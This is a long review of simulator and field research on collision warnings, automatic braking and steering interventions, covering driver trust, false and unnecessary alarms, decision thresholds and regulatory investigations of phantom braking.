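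A bigger problem is that half the lane closures in these scenarios led to an emergency. The systems also never misjudged the traffic. A driver who has just heard several correct warnings has good reason to obey the next, so the experiment probably makes warnings look more effective than they would be in ordinary traffic, where years may pass between emergencies. It probably also makes interventions look more acceptable, since none of the students experienced a mistaken one. Healthy people in their early twenties can also respond to a warning faster than many older drivers.

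Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared the same three conditions in the same type of simulator. They again found that both kinds of support prevented accidents and that acceptance depended on the situation. This may well be the earlier experiment or an extended version of it, so it is safer not to count the paper as independent evidence.

In *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) compared a warning with soft protection, whereas the 2006 results were for hard protection. Both kinds of support helped again, but warnings sometimes failed to keep the driver safe, and soft protection could be less effective when drivers reasoned incorrectly under uncertainty.

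### Why drivers accepted the braking better than the steering

Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that acceptance differs because people accept a machine that takes care of what they failed to do or could not do, but are reluctant to accept one that forbids what they want to do. They write that drivers were reluctant to accept hard protection even though it prevented accidents better than warnings did. The 2006 figures do not show that it was better, so the students may simply have preferred a system that worked as well and left them in control.

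The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. In the blind-spot cases, the car steered instead of braking, the driver could not override it, and the vehicle that made the intervention necessary was hard to see. When a car cut in and braked, the driver could see the reason for the automatic braking directly ahead. The students may have objected to an action they could not understand rather than to losing control itself.

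Inagaki and colleagues reported in 2007 that participants accepted a system that acted by itself as long as automation surprises were not possible. In preliminary experiments, Inagaki and Itoh found that drivers did not always appreciate an intervention when they did not understand its purpose, even though accidents had fallen greatly.

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) gives more direct evidence against the idea that drivers dislike being stopped. It again tested a lane change with a vehicle in the blind spot, and drivers accepted hard protection as readily as a warning or soft protection. If drivers objected to prohibition itself, they should have objected here too. The later system may have signalled its actions better, or the 2006 result may have been partly due to chance. Either way, ten students are too few to conclude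 that drivers will reject a car that overrules them.

### Soft protection compared with hard protection

The 2012 experiment also compared how well the systems worked, as did *Design and evaluation of steering protection for avoiding collisions* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2014). The two papers probably describe one experiment, because the systems and the situation match so closely. Hard protection prevented more collisions than either the warning or soft protection, which were about equal. In this situation, making the wheel heavier added little to an audible alert, since a driver who is convinced that the lane is clear can disregard either one.

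Itoh and Inagaki conclude that in some contexts designers may violate the principle that the human has final authority. Their results support hard protection against a vehicle that the driver cannot see. But in the tanker example the driver has information that the system does not use, and an experiment with vehicles in blind spots cannot show how often drivers have such information on real roads.

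Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) also compared soft with hard protection. In the second of its three experiments, 40 drivers with an average age of 38 changed lanes on a simulated highway while another vehicle was beside them or closing in from behind. The drivers were split into four groups of ten, and each driver faced four such hazards, for a total of 40 hazardous lane changes per group.

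One group had no help and collided in 27 of the 40 cases. A second group had a steering wheel that resisted the turn, and collided in 10. For a third group, the car disconnected the steering wheel from the tires and steered away from the hazard automatically, and nobody collided. The fourth group had an adaptive system that steered automatically if the other vehicle was in the blind spot and otherwise made the wheel resist. That group collided in 5.

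In the first experiment, the soft protection raised the torque that drivers needed to turn the wheel from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, like the one in the simulator, a driver would have to pull at the rim with a force equal to the weight of about 5 kilograms instead of half a kilogram. A driver would certainly notice that, but most adults could overcome it.

The experiment does not compare warnings with interventions, because no group had only a warning. A sound accompanied the heavier steering wheel, so drivers in the 10 collisions with soft protection had both an alert and physical resistance. The result shows the effect of removing the driver's ability to override the system when it can detect the hazard.

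Even if the 40 lane changes had been independent, having no collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of around 7%. They were not, since the same ten people made four each. The simulator's screens also hid the blind spot completely. Drivers in real cars can look over their shoulders, so automatic steering would probably have fewer crashes to prevent.

Drivers trusted the automatic steering less than the adaptive system, even though the automatic steering prevented more collisions. They also seem to have trusted the resisting wheel more than the automatic steering, as in the first experiment. Muslim and Itoh recommend the adaptive system as a balance between safety, driving performance and trust. Whether higher trust justifies five collisions in 40 depends on what low trust would lead to. Low trust could lead to deaths if it made drivers switch the system off, but drivers in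 this experiment could not do that.

### Hazards beyond the system's abilities

The advantage of automatic steering disappeared when Muslim and Itoh included hazards that the systems could not handle. In their first experiment, 24 drivers used the resisting wheel and 24 others used the automatic steering. Both systems could detect a vehicle in the blind spot, but not a fast vehicle approaching from farther back or a sudden stop by the vehicle in front just after the driver or the system had abandoned a lane change.

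Drivers collided in 39 of 96 events with the resisting wheel and in 43 of 96 with automatic steering. All the drivers had assumed that the systems were completely reliable. The experiment had no group that drove unaided, so it cannot show whether this belief made them crash more. It does show that hard protection is better only against the dangers it covers. Even full control of the steering doesn't help if the system fails to detect a vehicle, and a car that cancels a lane change can leave its driver close behind a vehicle that is stopping.

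Drivers with the resisting wheel turned it less during interventions than drivers with automatic steering did. Muslim and Itoh also argue that this shows they understood the system better, but the evidence is doubtful, because a wheel that takes almost ten times the usual force will turn less whether or not the driver understands it.

### A month of practice

In the third experiment, Muslim and Itoh tested whether drivers could learn to work with the adaptive system. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) describes the experiment more fully. Forty-two drivers came to the simulator once a week for a month. They drove without help in the first session and with the system in the second, after reading a two-page manual. They had half an hour of training with an illustrated manual before the third session and half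 an hour of practical training with the experimenters before the fourth.

Each driver faced the same four hazards in every session. The system steered automatically if the other vehicle was in the blind spot. It stiffened the steering wheel if the vehicle was partly visible ahead or in the mirror. If the vehicle was coming up fast from behind, the system stiffened the wheel the most and also slowed the car.

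| Muslim and Itoh, crashes in 42 lane changes per hazard | Session 1, no help | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly visible ahead (stiff wheel) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly visible in the mirror (stiff wheel) | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast vehicle from behind (stiff wheel, slowing) | 21 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Blind spot (automatic steering) | 35 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| All hazards, out of 168 | 77 | 26 | 8 | 0 |

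For drivers new to the system, the stiff wheel immediately prevented nearly all crashes when the other vehicle was partly visible. When the vehicle was approaching fast from behind, crashes fell only from 21 to 16. Muslim and Itoh note that a driver may see such a vehicle but misjudge its speed and feel that the gap is safe. Such mistaken beliefs lead people to push through soft protection, and these crashes took two more sessions to disappear. Automatic steering did not stop all the blind-spot crashes at first either. Drivers could not override it, but they still controlled their speed.

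Because the simulator could not reliably register contact, Muslim and Itoh counted any approach with a time to collision below one second as a crash, and one between one and two seconds as a near-crash. Even in the last session, they recorded 21 near-crashes, 18 of them in the blind-spot scenario.

It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the training. No comparison group spent the month driving without the system, or with the system but without training. Each participant made about 40 drives over the month, and by the fourth session many must have expected a vehicle in the next lane. Their braking time, measured from the start of an intervention or of their own evasive steering, fell from 1.63 seconds in the first session to 0.67 in the last. Muslim and Itoh acknowledge that repeated hazards may explain part of this drop. Participants also could not see or feel their crashes.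 This kept a frightening experience from changing how they drove afterwards, but they also missed the feedback a real collision would give.

The drivers' ratings of the system's effectiveness and of their own understanding of it rose with each session. Their trust and acceptance rose between the second and third sessions, then dipped in the fourth, even though they had no crashes in that session. The dip narrowly missed statistical significance. Muslim and Itoh suggest that the drivers' understanding of the system had changed. If so, training may have helped partly by teaching drivers what the system could not do, although this would also make them trust it slightly less.

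### A planned comparison in older drivers

Most participants in these experiments were students or adults in their thirties. Older drivers might benefit more from an intervention because they tend to react more slowly, but they might also mind it more. Researchers at the University of Connecticut aim to find out. In *Evaluating Older Drivers’ Reaction to Forward Collision Warning (FCW)*, Shirani, Olufowobi and Rothermel (2025) review earlier research and report that older people are often hesitant about new safety systems because they worry about usability, complexity and loss of control, but like features that make driving safer without undermining their control.

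Their report covers only the preparation for the experiment, so it has no results yet. They plan to test drivers aged 65 and over in a simulator with forward collision warning alone, automatic emergency braking alone, or both. Some of the drivers will be distracted. The drivers will answer questionnaires about how much they trust the systems and how effective they found them.

This design separates the warning from the braking, which researchers can rarely do with new cars on the road. It could show whether the 2006 results for automatic braking hold for people about 45 years older. But the plan does not list a condition with neither system, so the experiment may show which system helps older drivers more without showing how much either one helps.

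## How false and unneeded warnings weaken response

Every warning was correct in the simulators of Lee and colleagues and of Inagaki and Itoh, but warnings in real cars often sound when no crash is coming. Two causes are imperfect sensors and the rarity of danger, which means that even an excellent system will sound mostly in harmless moments.

### Why most alarms are false

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that a system can detect nearly every danger and seldom sound in a harmless situation, yet still produce mostly false alarms.

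To see why, suppose a system assesses a large number of traffic situations, and a share *p* of them are dangerous. The hit rate *H* is the share of dangerous situations in which the alarm sounds, so true alarms occur in *pH* of all situations. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless situations in which it sounds, so false alarms occur in (1 − *p*)*F* of all situations. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the probability that an alarm is true:

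P(danger given alarm) = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The formula only distinguishes dangerous from harmless situations, so "false" here includes unnecessary alarms. The table applies the formula to a million situations, 1 in 10,000 of them dangerous, with a system that detects 99% of the dangers.

| Per million situations | *F* = 0.01 | *F* = 0.001 | *F* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 99 | 99 | 99 |
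| Missed dangers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 1% | about 9% | about 50% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the system classifies 99% of all situations correctly, yet only about one alarm in 100 is true. Detecting every danger would hardly help, because it would add just one true alarm per million situations. Only a much lower false-alarm rate would make the alarms believable, and that is hard to achieve when a warning has to come early.

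The result also depends on what counts as dangerous. *p* is tiny if the definition covers only situations that would otherwise end in a crash, but *p* and the share of true alarms are both much larger if it covers any situation in which a careful driver would want to look up.

A driver can reasonably respond to an alarm that is nearly always false. If the chance of danger is 1 in 10,000 and the false-alarm rate is 0.01, an alarm raises that chance to about 1 in 100. That justifies a glance at the road, which takes almost no effort, but not hard braking.

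Drivers can trust the system's silence much more than its alarms. Even if the system missed half of all dangers, only about one silence in 20,000 would be a missed danger. If it also had a false-alarm rate of 0.01, its driver would hear about 200 false alarms for every missed danger. Some laboratory experiments include as many misses as false alarms, so their participants experience far more misses than drivers do.

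False alarms also complicate Inagaki and Sheridan's comparison between warnings and automatic braking, because their equation for warnings treats the probability that the driver responds in time as independent of how often the system sounds. Suppose engineers make a system more sensitive, so that it detects 99% of dangers instead of 80%, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of drivers who respond in time from 80% to 60%. The warning would then prevent 59% of the crashes instead of 64%. Automatic braking does not need the driver to believe a warning, but false interventions have their own drawbacks.

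### What drivers learn from false alarms and misses

By Meyer's distinction, false alarms should lower compliance and misses should lower reliance. Researchers call the loss of compliance the cry-wolf effect.

Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, measured drivers' trust and how quickly they braked after warnings in a driving simulator. Eight employees of the Japan Automobile Research Institute each made 15 drives of about three minutes, following a car at 80 km/h. In every drive, the car ahead slowed rapidly once, at an unpredictable moment. The system gave false alarms in drives 7 to 9 and worked correctly in the rest. Drivers took longer to brake after a warning during those three drives. They were still slower in the last six, when every alarm was correct again, and their trust did not fully recover.

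Nine other employees made the same drives, except that in drives 7 to 9 the alarm failed to sound when the car ahead slowed. They then braked significantly later than they did with no warning system, apparently because they had come to wait for the alarm. The delays were generally longest among the drivers who had trusted the system most.

Trust fell further after missing alarms than after false ones, but missing alarms were easy to notice in this experiment because drivers saw the car ahead slow rapidly and heard nothing. The experiment was also very small, and no group had correct alarms throughout, so some of the change over the 15 drives could have other causes. Practice would normally make drivers brake faster, though, so the slower braking after false alarms probably reflects a real loss of compliance.

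### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, found that people do not fully separate compliance (responding to alarms) from reliance (trusting the silence when there is no alarm). If the two were independent, a driver annoyed by false alarms would ignore more alarms but trust the silence as much as before.

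In their experiment, which did not involve driving, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a voice alert that was always correct. For a third group, the alert caught all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 trials. For the fourth, the alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

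| Dixon and colleagues, average response time to a failure | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Failures with a correct alert | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance, since people with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts about as fast as people with the perfect aid. False alarms reduced compliance so much that people responded more slowly than they would have without any aid. People who got false alarms still agreed with 93% of the correct alerts, so they seem to have checked the gauge before responding rather than ignored the voice.

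Surprisingly, the group whose aid gave false alarms performed poorly with the joystick even before any alert. That aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. Their average tracking error in these periods was 243, compared with 182 for the group with misses and no more than 131 for the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, but the group with false alarms did significantly worse than the group with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance.

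One of their explanations is that people notice false alarms more than misses, and then come to see the whole system as unreliable. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* by making both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students had to decide whether a blurred image contained the digit 3. Before each decision, a red or green cue showed the computer's answer, and after each image the students learned whether they had been right.

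Students also relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct, but showed no reliance on them when only 75% of the red cues were correct, even though 90% of the green cues were correct in both conditions. The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how much students complied with the red ones. This is the same asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found, so a difference in visibility can't be the whole explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so that any sign of unreliability makes them keep checking.

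Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) gave 88 people a flight task and a secondary signaling system that was 60% or 90% reliable. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. Trust helped explain why false alarms lowered compliance, but the evidence indicated that it did not explain why misses lowered reliance. People may watch more closely after misses simply because they realize they need to.

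*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) also found that people adjusted separately to how often alarms were right and how often silence was right. In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Schuler found that people checked the automation's judgment against other information more often when the automation performed worse. This fits the slow but mostly correct responses of Dixon and colleagues' participants. For a driver, checking means looking at the road, which may be all that a warning needs to achieve. The delay is dangerous, though, because a second spent deciding whether to believe an alarm uses up much of the available warning time.

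A system that gives many false alarms so that it misses very little can improve performance on another task. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots perform a tracking task while monitoring a display for aircraft on a collision course. They compared an alert that gave equal numbers of false alarms and misses with one that gave four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the second alert but tracked better, presumably because they felt less need to watch the traffic display. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because misses have worse consequences.

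The evidence that false alarms lower compliance is fairly strong, but their effect on reliance is unsettled. Lower reliance may even be good in a car. Dixon and colleagues treated it as a drawback because checking the gauge took attention from the joystick task. But a driver who doesn't trust a collision warning to sound when it should has to check the road, which drivers should be watching anyway.

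### False alarms compared with unnecessary alarms

The base-rate formula counts a beep on an empty road and a beep at a car about to turn off the road as the same mistake, although drivers can understand only the second. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested whether this difference matters.

One classification sorts alarms by whether the designers intended them, whether the driver can understand what caused them, and whether they are useful. A false alarm meets none of these criteria, while an unnecessary alarm meets the first two but is not useful.

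Sixty-four drivers aged 20 to 35, in four groups of 16, drove through a simulated city for about 27 minutes at 35 mph. Half of each group also searched through phrases on a touchscreen. Every driver encountered the same 17 events. Twelve needed no response, such as a parking vehicle realigning itself or a car ahead slowing gently to turn right. Four were more severe versions of these events that required braking or steering. In the last event, a parked vehicle suddenly pulled out.

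One group had no warnings, and a second had a correct alarm for each of the five critical events. The third and fourth groups heard these five alarms plus 12 others. The third group's extra alarms were unnecessary, sounding at each of the 12 harmless events, while the fourth group's were false, sounding 100 metres before or after those events. The last two systems were equally inaccurate, with 29% of their alarms signalling a critical event.

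| Lees and Lee | Accurate system | Unnecessary alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 5 of 5 | 5 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Drivers braked after an unneeded alarm | – | 82% | 35% |
| Average speed reduction after it | – | 3.35 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Drivers unsurprisingly braked more at unnecessary alarms, since there was a vehicle to brake for. Their behavior in the four severe events is more informative because all three systems gave the same correct warning. Drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had heard false alarms slowed down less than those with either of the other systems and swerved more often, much like drivers with no warning.

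False alarms clearly reduced trust. Unnecessary alarms increased compliance and may also have increased trust. Average trust was higher than with the accurate system, though Lees and Lee describe the two levels as similar. Even 12 unnecessary alarms in under half an hour did not lower trust.

The unnecessary alarms may have partly served as practice. Each severe event was a variation on a harmless one, so drivers who got unnecessary alarms had already heard the warning three times in almost the same scene. In the last event, which was less like the others, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they braked or how much they slowed. But each driver faced that event only once, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

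The warning still had some benefit despite false alarms. In the severe events, distracted drivers who had received false alarms released the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers who had no warning. Their later response was weaker, which suggests that they looked up at the sound but then waited to see the danger for themselves.

The accurate system also had a drawback. Among drivers who were not doing the touchscreen task, those with the accurate system released the accelerator later than those with unnecessary alarms or no warnings. Lees and Lee suspect that these drivers had learned to wait for the alarm, as the drivers in Abe and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. Occasional unnecessary alarms might keep drivers alert to situations that can become dangerous.

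Lees and Lee recommend that designers put more effort into eliminating false alarms than unnecessary ones. That priority seems right, but the experiment can't show that drivers will tolerate unnecessary alarms for years. The drivers heard roughly one alarm per mile for less than half an hour, and Lees and Lee warn that unnecessary alarms may become annoying with longer exposure.

### How much reliability matters

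Bliss and Acton (2003), in *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, had 70 people drive a simulator with collision alarms that were true 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Drivers responded to the alarms and swerved significantly better when the alarms were more reliable. Results were similar when the same people repeated the test with alarms that sounded from a particular direction. But drivers still failed to avoid collisions after reliable alarms, so believing a warning was not enough to prevent a crash.

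All three reliability levels are far above the 1% in the base-rate example, so the experiment does not show how drivers respond when reliability is that low. If responses get worse as reliability falls from 100% to 50%, they might become very poor at 1%. But drivers might also learn to treat such an alarm as a prompt to look, and the decline would then level off.

Unreliable alarms can also make drivers respond when they should not. In *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007) had 40 drivers complete two simulated drives with 32 alarms each. Three quarters of the alarms were true in one drive, and one quarter in the other. The alarms warned of frontal collisions, lane drift to either side, and vehicles approaching fast from behind.

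Drivers correctly took no evasive action at 98.3% of false alarms when most alarms were true, but at only 60.7% when most were false. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, in which drivers who have heard many false alarms are readier to ignore the next. Drivers were also overconfident about recognizing false alarms. Perhaps the frequent alarms left them less able to check each one while they also did mental arithmetic, but the experiment does not settle this.

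Drivers responded to true warnings of frontal collisions and lane drifts about equally fast in both drives. Only their responses to warnings about vehicles approaching from behind were slower when most alarms were false. Drivers could see a frontal hazard as soon as they looked up, but they had to search for one behind them. This suggests that false alarms do the most harm when the danger is hard to verify. But each driver got only about two true alarms of each type in the less reliable drive, so the evidence is limited.

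### How often warnings sound on real roads

Real drivers hear far fewer alarms than these participants did. Lees and Lee cite a field test for NHTSA in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning switched on. It sounded about once per 100 miles, including 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would hear about 120 warnings, 54 of them false. Most of the other 66 warnings must be unnecessary, since hardly anyone would crash dozens of times a year without them.

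Truck drivers heard more warnings in a trial for the U.S. Department of Transportation, in which 18 commercial drivers covered 601,844 miles over ten months. Their ten heavy trucks carried a prototype that combined three warnings. Transport Topics' *Integrated Safety Systems Get High Marks From Drivers Who Participated in Testing* gives the warning rates.

| Truck trial, warnings per 100 miles | All | Invalid | Share invalid |
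|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 3.3 | 1.8 | 55% |
| Lane departure | 13 | 1.6 | 12% |
| Lane change or merge | 2 | 1.6 | 80% |

On a 500-mile day, a driver would hear about 90 warnings, and 25 of them would be invalid. Many drivers said the false warnings distracted or annoyed them, though they approved of the system overall. The lane departure warning sounded most often but had the lowest share of invalid warnings, so the number of warnings alone is a poor measure of how reliable they are.

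Automatic braking is much rarer than warnings. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018), in *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, collected data from 1,021 Cadillacs over nearly 12 million miles. The cars braked by themselves or added force to the driver's braking 1.04 times per 10,000 miles, or about once a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. In 44% of the cars this never happened during the study. Warnings were about a hundred times as frequent in the earlier NHTSA test, although the two studies used different cars. Drivers therefore get plenty of experience, much of it unfavorable, to judge a warning system by, but very little to judge automatic braking by.

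### Whether drivers stop responding

In a companion field trial for the U.S. Department of Transportation, 108 people drove cars with a similar set of warnings for 40 days, with the warnings off for the first 12 days and on for the next 28. Lane departures fell from 14.6 to 7.6 per 100 miles once the warnings were on, a drop large enough to suggest that drivers were not simply ignoring them. However, the period without warnings always came first, and four weeks may be too short for drivers to lose patience. The result also concerns lane warnings, which had few invalid alerts in the truck trial, so it may not apply to forward collision warnings.

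Drivers ignored some alerts in the trials. One lesson the U.S. Department of Transportation drew was to filter alerts by location where drivers choose not to respond to repeated warnings. A driver who hears the same beep at the same bend every morning has good reason to ignore it there. If the driver still responds to warnings elsewhere, this does less harm than responding less to all warnings. Other drivers may switch the system off and lose the true warnings too.

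### Reducing unneeded alerts

The warning rates in these trials come from equipment that is more than ten years old, so they are a poor guide to cars sold in 2026. LeBlanc and a coauthor found that a newer camera-based GM system braked for pedestrians about once per 590,000 miles, but data on automatic braking can't show how often a system warns, because it can brake very rarely and still warn often.

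Better sensors should mainly reduce false alarms, such as those from roadside objects on a curve. In the base-rate example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.001 would remove nine-tenths of the false alarms, but only about 9% of all alarms would then be true. Better sensors would do less to reduce unnecessary alarms, because a system may measure the distance to a slowing car perfectly without detecting that the driver has seen it and is about to brake.

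The Delphi project that produced Smith and colleagues' experiments tried to supply this missing information by tracking the driver's head and adapting the alerts to the driver's attention. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, this cut lane departure alerts by at least 88% and forward collision alerts by 60 to 70%. Head tracking was difficult, which caused many of the remaining unnecessary alerts. In reducing unneeded alerts, the system would probably also give some forward collision warnings too late to drivers who needed them.

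## False braking and false steering

Drivers and journalists often call false braking "phantom braking". A driver can ignore a needless beep, but a car that brakes for nothing has already lost speed by the time the driver realizes that the road is clear. The jolt may startle the driver into a mistake, such as swerving, and a car behind may cause the kind of rear-end crash that automatic braking is meant to prevent.

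### The seconds after a false intervention

The danger of false braking depends heavily on how long the car brakes. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closes an investigation of Tesla cars, describes a typical complaint in which a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres a second loses 15 mph over two seconds, and another car is following one second behind. Even if the second driver did nothing, the cars would not touch for almost five seconds, so most drivers would notice in time.

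Now suppose the first car brakes at 8 metres per second squared until it stops. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes just as hard. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they start braking, so the gap must be at least the 37.5 metres the second car travels while its driver reacts. The actual gap is 25 metres, so the cars collide at a closing speed of about 43 km/h.

The driver in front can end the braking early by pressing the accelerator, as the Tesla owners who complained typically did. But moving a foot takes time, and a driver who has just felt the car brake hard has good reason to check the road before overriding the system. The override is therefore most useful when false braking lasts several seconds.

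False steering puts the driver at risk from traffic beside the car rather than behind it. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If a mistaken correction moves the car sideways at half a metre a second, it reaches the line in 1.6 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel can resist a small correction almost at once, but one who has let go may need most of that time to respond.

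### How false interventions arise

A car that brakes or steers by itself has to estimate what is ahead and where it is going, and it can get either wrong. Cameras can mistake a shadow for an object. Many of the Tesla complaints came from fast roads with shadows across them in sunny weather, and NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

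Radar detects metal well, but many automotive radars measure height poorly, so an overpass can look like a stopped vehicle. A parked car on the outside of a bend can cause false braking even if the sensors locate it perfectly, because it is briefly straight ahead and the system has to predict that the driver will steer. Lane systems can lose a faded line or follow an old one that road crews left beside the temporary markings.

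French authorities have been investigating false braking since August 2025. According to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*, they are examining software failures, badly calibrated sensors and weather that disturbs the sensors' signals.

Sometimes the object is real but the car reacts too early. TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles for Unintended Braking* explains that Hyundai's software could be too sensitive to how close an object ahead was, so the car braked before the driver would have expected it. This is more like an unnecessary alarm than a false one, because the driver may see what the car is braking for, although the distinction makes little difference to the driver behind.

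### How sure the car should be before it acts

Suppose a needed intervention avoids a harm *L*, a false one costs *K*, and the probability of danger is *p*. On average, acting gains *pL* and costs (1 − *p*)*K*. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the cost:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*K*, or equivalently *p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*)

A warning helps only if the driver follows it. If the driver follows it with probability *c*, the average gain falls to *pcL* and the threshold becomes *K* / (*K* + *cL*).

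The costs in the table are purely illustrative. A crash costs 1,000, false braking normally costs 50, and a false warning costs 1.

| Illustrative case | *K* | Harm avoided if the danger is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that drivers follow half the time | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Warning that drivers follow one time in ten | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Braking | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Braking with another car close behind | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

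With these figures, a warning is worthwhile once the chance of danger reaches 1 in 500, but braking is worthwhile only once it reaches about 1 in 21. A car's sensors can therefore provide enough evidence for a warning well before they provide enough for braking. The last row suggests that a car should also take account of what is behind it.

A threshold of 4.8% still seems low, since a car that braked exactly at that point would be wrong 20 times out of 21. The threshold follows from assuming that a crash is 20 times as bad as false braking. Someone who thinks 20 mistakes in 21 is too many would have to rate false braking as more than one-twentieth as bad as a crash.

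The calculation also compares braking with doing nothing, although most cars can warn the driver too. Braking helps more than a warning only in the half of dangerous cases where the driver would not have followed the warning. It therefore avoids an extra 500 in harm on average when there is danger, but does 49 more harm than a warning when there is none. The car should choose braking over a warning only when the probability of danger is above 49/549, or 8.9%. This threshold falls as drivers follow fewer warnings, reaching 5.2% if they follow just one in ten.

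The model treats *c* as fixed, although false warnings can make drivers less likely to follow later ones. If each false warning lowered the chance that a driver follows the next true one by 0.1 percentage points, the average harm from a false warning would double from 1 to 2, and the threshold would rise from 0.2% to 0.4%. The model also leaves out the harm done if false braking leads drivers to switch the system off, since they then lose its protection in every later emergency.

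A system that waits another half-second before braking can detect danger more reliably, but braking then prevents less harm. Some of the risk from false braking falls on the driver behind, who did not choose the system.

The biggest weakness of a braking threshold is that it depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, the probability of a collision. A system that mistakes a shadow for a truck may calculate a 90% chance of a collision and brake even if the threshold is strict.

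### Investigations and recalls

When NHTSA suspects a defect, it begins with a preliminary evaluation. It can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, the last step before it can seek a recall, according to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*.

Most of the figures below come from case files such as NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), on the Volkswagen Atlas, and NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), on Daimler trucks. Claims Journal (2019) gives the Nissan figures, and Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* covers the Hyundai recall. The injury column counts reports that mention an injury, except for Nissan and Hyundai, where it counts injuries.

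| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Crashes | Injuries | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | nearly 3 million | 1,294 | 47 | 93 | Engineering analysis since 2024, no recall announced |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 3 | Engineering analysis since January 2025, no recall announced |
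| Volkswagen Atlas | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | 4 | Engineering analysis since December 2024, still pending in March 2026 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 | Engineering analysis since October 2025 |
| Nissan Rogue | over 550,000 | over 840 | 14 | 5 | Investigation opened in 2019 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 4 | Recall, May 2026 |

Unlike the other cases, the Tesla case concerned systems that assist the driver continuously (adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving) rather than emergency braking. NHTSA closed it because the cars stayed in their lanes, did not stop completely, and did not lose enough speed to cause a collision with the vehicle behind. Tesla had also changed its software in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

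The larger Honda investigation has grown a great deal since it opened, when NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) listed 278 complaints and six crashes among 1.73 million vehicles. The later figures cover more model years, and the 47 crashes include reports from Honda as well as from owners. Of the 1,294 owners who complained directly to NHTSA, 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury.

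Honda argued that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records the same argument from Honda about the Insight and Passport. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both sides could be right in different cases. A driver may mistake justified braking for false braking, particularly if it prevents the crash that would have shown it was needed. But such a mistake cannot easily explain braking on an empty road.

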